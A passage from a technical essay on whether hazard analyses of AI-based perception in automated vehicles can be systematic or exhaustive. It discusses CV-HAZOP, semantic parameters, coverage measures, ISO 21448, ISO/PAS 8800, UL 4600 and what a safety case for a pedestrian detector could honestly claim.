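CV-HAZOP meets that standard because the experts considered every pairing in their table. They also worked separately before comparing answers, which is stricter than the usual practice in a plant team, where the group discusses each deviation once.

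*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) adds a second argument. It accepts that an AI model needs a careful definition of its input space, but notes that any system in open surroundings does too. An emergency brake with a radar and hand-written rules will also meet more situations than its designers can list. If engineers may call the analysis of that brake systematic, using a neural network does not by itself make an analysis unsystematic. The paper does count some problems as specific to AI, such as using class labels and class distributions to argue that a dataset covers the input space well enough.

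### Why a trained model is different

The plant analogy is incomplete because, in a plant, the limits on the list come largely from outside the team. The drawing fixes the nodes, and physics ties many of a fluid's properties together. A team chooses rain, lighting and pose as semantic parameters because people find them meaningful, but a network that has learned from examples may respond to quite different properties.

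*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives the example of training data with too few people in yellow clothing. A model trained on it might not recognise someone in yellow as a construction worker, or even as a person. A team could add clothing colour to its list, but it could not learn from physics or a drawing that yellow matters more than green.

A team that starts from the accident could easily leave out the colour of an obstacle. Czarnecki and Kuwajima sort the conditions of a driving scene by whether they affect the harm a driving error can do and whether they affect what the sensors receive. An obstacle's colour does not make a crash into it worse, but it does change the camera image. Engineers have to test the detector to find out whether colour makes it miss the obstacle.

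This reply is strongest for pipes and vessels. Physics does not limit the ways an operator can misread a gauge, so part of a plant analysis is as open-ended as the analysis of a street scene. In the Finnish comparison with real accidents, analyses did best on equipment and worst on management, which fits the idea that an analysis is most complete where something outside the team limits the list of deviations.

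Engineers can estimate how far a particular model respects their parameters. They draw an image at random, draw a second one from the same cell, and check whether the model gets one right and the other wrong. Let *D* be the share of such pairs with different verdicts and *e* the model's overall error rate. If the parameters had no bearing on the errors, *D* would be 2*e*(1 − *e*). If they explained every error, *D* would be zero. This gives a simple measure:

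share of the variation explained = 1 − *D* / (2*e*(1 − *e*))

For a detector that misses 10% of pedestrians, *D* would be 18% if the parameters were irrelevant. If the engineers observe 9%, the parameters explain half of the variation between successes and failures. The other half comes from chance or from something the list does not name.

The measure applies only to the kinds of image in the sample, so it does not cover adversarial perturbations. It also stops working if engineers add so many parameters that most cells contain only one image, because there is then no second image to draw.

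The reply therefore refutes the claim to completeness, but the analysis can still be systematic in the first two senses. A team can still apply a stated procedure to every semantic parameter and record what it did. For a plant, that work also gives some assurance about the equipment itself, whereas engineers have to test a trained model separately to get that assurance.

### "Exhaustive" and its caveats

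The people who devised these methods sometimes claim more than their own caveats allow. Zendel and colleagues want an "exhaustive checklist" but write in the same paper that theirs is "not considered final". Both can be true if "exhaustive" means that the checklist covers every pairing in the table, but a reader who thinks it means every deviation that could occur in the real world will expect far more.

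The same ambiguity affects the coverage figures. Zendel and colleagues propose reporting the share of relevant hazards that a dataset contains, such as 70%, as a measure of completeness, but this share counts only the hazards on their list. If the list held 80% of the visual hazards that matter, a dataset with 70% of the listed hazards would be guaranteed to contain only 56% of all the hazards that matter.

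Even the number of relevant entries is uncertain. If the 106 entries that the experts could not decide on were all relevant and the KITTI road dataset contained none of them, its coverage would fall from 26% to 19%.

Qi and colleagues write that their three-level method "aims to exhaustively cover all potential hazards". They concede that analysts may not be able to identify every hazard at the whole-system level, so they add two lower levels. They also describe guidewords as a systematic and consistent way of brainstorming, but the process is systematic only after experts have chosen the guidewords, and that choice is "quite subjective".

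Such caveats are to the authors' credit. The trouble starts when an engineer copies "exhaustive" into a safety document and leaves the caveat behind.

### What the standards ask for

Car makers do not have to claim that they have found every hazard. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, covers hazards from inadequate specifications or limited performance. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) published the current edition in June 2022, and a second edition was still a working draft in July 2026.

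ISO asks for the absence of unreasonable risk and accepts that a specification may have unknown gaps. One of its examples is a car that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. The developer sets an acceptance criterion, such as one accident in a certain number of kilometres, and then a validation target, such as a test drive of a certain length without hazardous behaviour. If the accepted rate were one hazardous event per million kilometres, the developer would need to drive about three million kilometres without one to be 95% confident of meeting it.

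The standard treats the residual risk from known hazardous scenarios separately from the risk from unknown ones. It also covers the period after release, which had no clause of its own in the preliminary 2019 version. Joint deviations are included under the term "multiple-point functional insufficiency", which ISO uses for a weakness in one component that leads to hazardous behaviour only together with weaknesses in others.

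According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, the standard suggests finding such weaknesses by analysing the system's architecture but gives no concrete method. They apply guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to the behaviour of the whole car to get deviations such as too little braking, then work back to the errors that could cause each deviation.

For AI components, the more specific document is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024). According to its introduction, AI has too many applications and changes too quickly for detailed requirements to ensure an acceptably low residual risk. Developers must instead build a safety argument for their own project and re-evaluate it periodically. ISO has listed the document for revision since February 2026.

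*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources from which ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving safety requirements for an AI system, including the definition of the input space, safety analyses and weaknesses found in operation. Under this approach, developers revise the input space, which suits semantic parameters well because engineers can add yellow clothing after the first missed detection.

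However, ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to ISO 21448 and other standards for the whole vehicle. If Czarnecki and Kuwajima are right that ISO 21448 lacks a concrete method, developers will get little help from either document in deciding which semantic parameters to list.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that permitted error rates for the AI component are also missing for cars that drive themselves but may ask the user to take over. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already derived these rates from the acceptable risk for the vehicle. Without them, a team cannot tell whether the failures outside its parameter list are rare enough to accept.

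*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) builds a safety argument for a language model in a vehicle, with delayed steering as the hazardous event. It finds that the existing solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and for ISO 21448 are incomplete for language models.

### Koopman and Widen's objection

Koopman and Widen accept that ISO 21448 allows for unknown hazards and for improvement after release, but object that it "presumes that complete-enough specifications can be developed" before the first car goes on sale. This may be impossible if most of the danger comes from a very large number of very rare hazards, a pattern they call heavy-tailed.

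The table compares two invented cases in which a car meets hazards at the same rate. In both, the developer drives ten million kilometres before release and fixes every kind of hazard it meets.

| | 100 kinds of hazard | 10,000 kinds of hazard |
|---|---|---|
| How often a car meets each kind | Once per million km | Once per 100 million km |
| How often it meets a hazard of any kind | Once per 10,000 km | Once per 10,000 km |
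| Kinds found before release | All 100 | About 950 |
| How often it meets a hazard after the fixes | Almost never | Once per 11,000 km |

In the second case, the developer has found and fixed hundreds of problems, but the car is hardly any safer. A long list of fixed problems is therefore poor evidence that few remain. A better sign is how often test drivers still meet hazards of a kind they haven't seen before.

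Koopman and Widen describe a varied set of incidents but do not measure how heavy the tail is. One driverless taxi followed an articulated bus, tracked only its front half and ran into the rear. The guideword "part of" describes this error well in hindsight. Another taxi drove into wet concrete at a construction site. These cases show that odd situations occur, but not what share of the total risk such situations make up, because Koopman and Widen chose them as illustrations.

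They prefer the approach of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL 4600, third edition, 2023). UL asks for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. It also supplies long lists of prompts, which work much like guidewords, to help developers think of unusual conditions. According to Koopman and Widen, UL also requires developers to track safety performance indicators and feed what they learn on the road back into the design.

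A defender of ISO 21448 could reply that somebody has to judge the risk acceptable when a car is released. UL 4600 also involves that judgement. The two standards differ mainly in how much confidence the developer may place in it. Under UL 4600, as Koopman and Widen describe it, the developer can expect the risk to be acceptable at release while admitting that this expectation is quite uncertain. That position is more realistic for an analysis built on semantic parameters, because the team has no outside check on its list until the cars are in use.

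### What a safety case could claim

A safety case should state the scope within which the analysis was complete, instead of calling it "systematic" or "exhaustive" without qualification. The sample below is for an imaginary pedestrian detector with ten semantic parameters, each with four values.

> The team analysed pedestrian detection on town streets by day and night, using the ten parameters in Annex A to describe each scene. Annex B gives the reasons for leaving out one impossible pair of values and four parameters that only a second, independent team proposed. The 25 test scenes contain all 719 possible pairs of values, and the detector found the pedestrian in all 29 independent images of each scene. At least 4,648 of the 7,648 possible combinations of three values do not occur in these scenes. The team did not test deliberately altered images or sensor faults. Reviewers examined 30,000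 randomly chosen encounters with pedestrians on the streets where the cars will operate and found no relevant feature missing from both annexes. If the operator finds one later, the team will revise the list and this claim.

The numbers in the second paragraph come from the earlier array of 24 tests for ten four-valued parameters. Excluding one pair of values removes the 32 triples that contain it, leaving 7,648, and the array then needs one more scene. Each scene contains 120 triples, so the 25 scenes contain at most 3,000 of those that remain.

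The earlier calculation showed that 29 images of a scene would very probably reveal a miss rate of 10%, but a detector that misses a few per cent of pedestrians could still pass.

The third paragraph is the only one about hazards that nobody listed. It implies with 95% confidence that fewer than one encounter in 10,000 contains an unlisted relevant feature, provided the sample represents future use and the reviewers recognise such a feature when they see it. The second condition is doubtful, because people may not notice what confuses a network. Even if both conditions hold, a fleet that meets a million pedestrians a day could have up to 100 such encounters in that time.

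In terms of the four meanings, the sample claims a procedure and a record. It reports a comparison with a second team, including the disagreement, and does not claim to be complete. Koopman and Widen argue that a safety case should also cover what happens outside the conditions a car was designed for, because a car without a driver must itself notice when it has left them and respond safely. To satisfy them, the developer would have to add how the car detects, for example, a sudden downpour heavier than any rain in Annex A.

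Developers have the most reason to cut the statement about omissions. Koopman and Widen warn that companies that care mainly about compliance will read a standard's definitions in whatever way costs them least. Developers may be tempted to treat coverage figures the same way. If the team dropped five of its ten parameters, 16 scenes would be enough to cover every pair of the remaining values, and the team could still report 100% pair coverage in its safety case. A reader could tell only from the list in Annex A whether the analysis had covered ten parameters or five.
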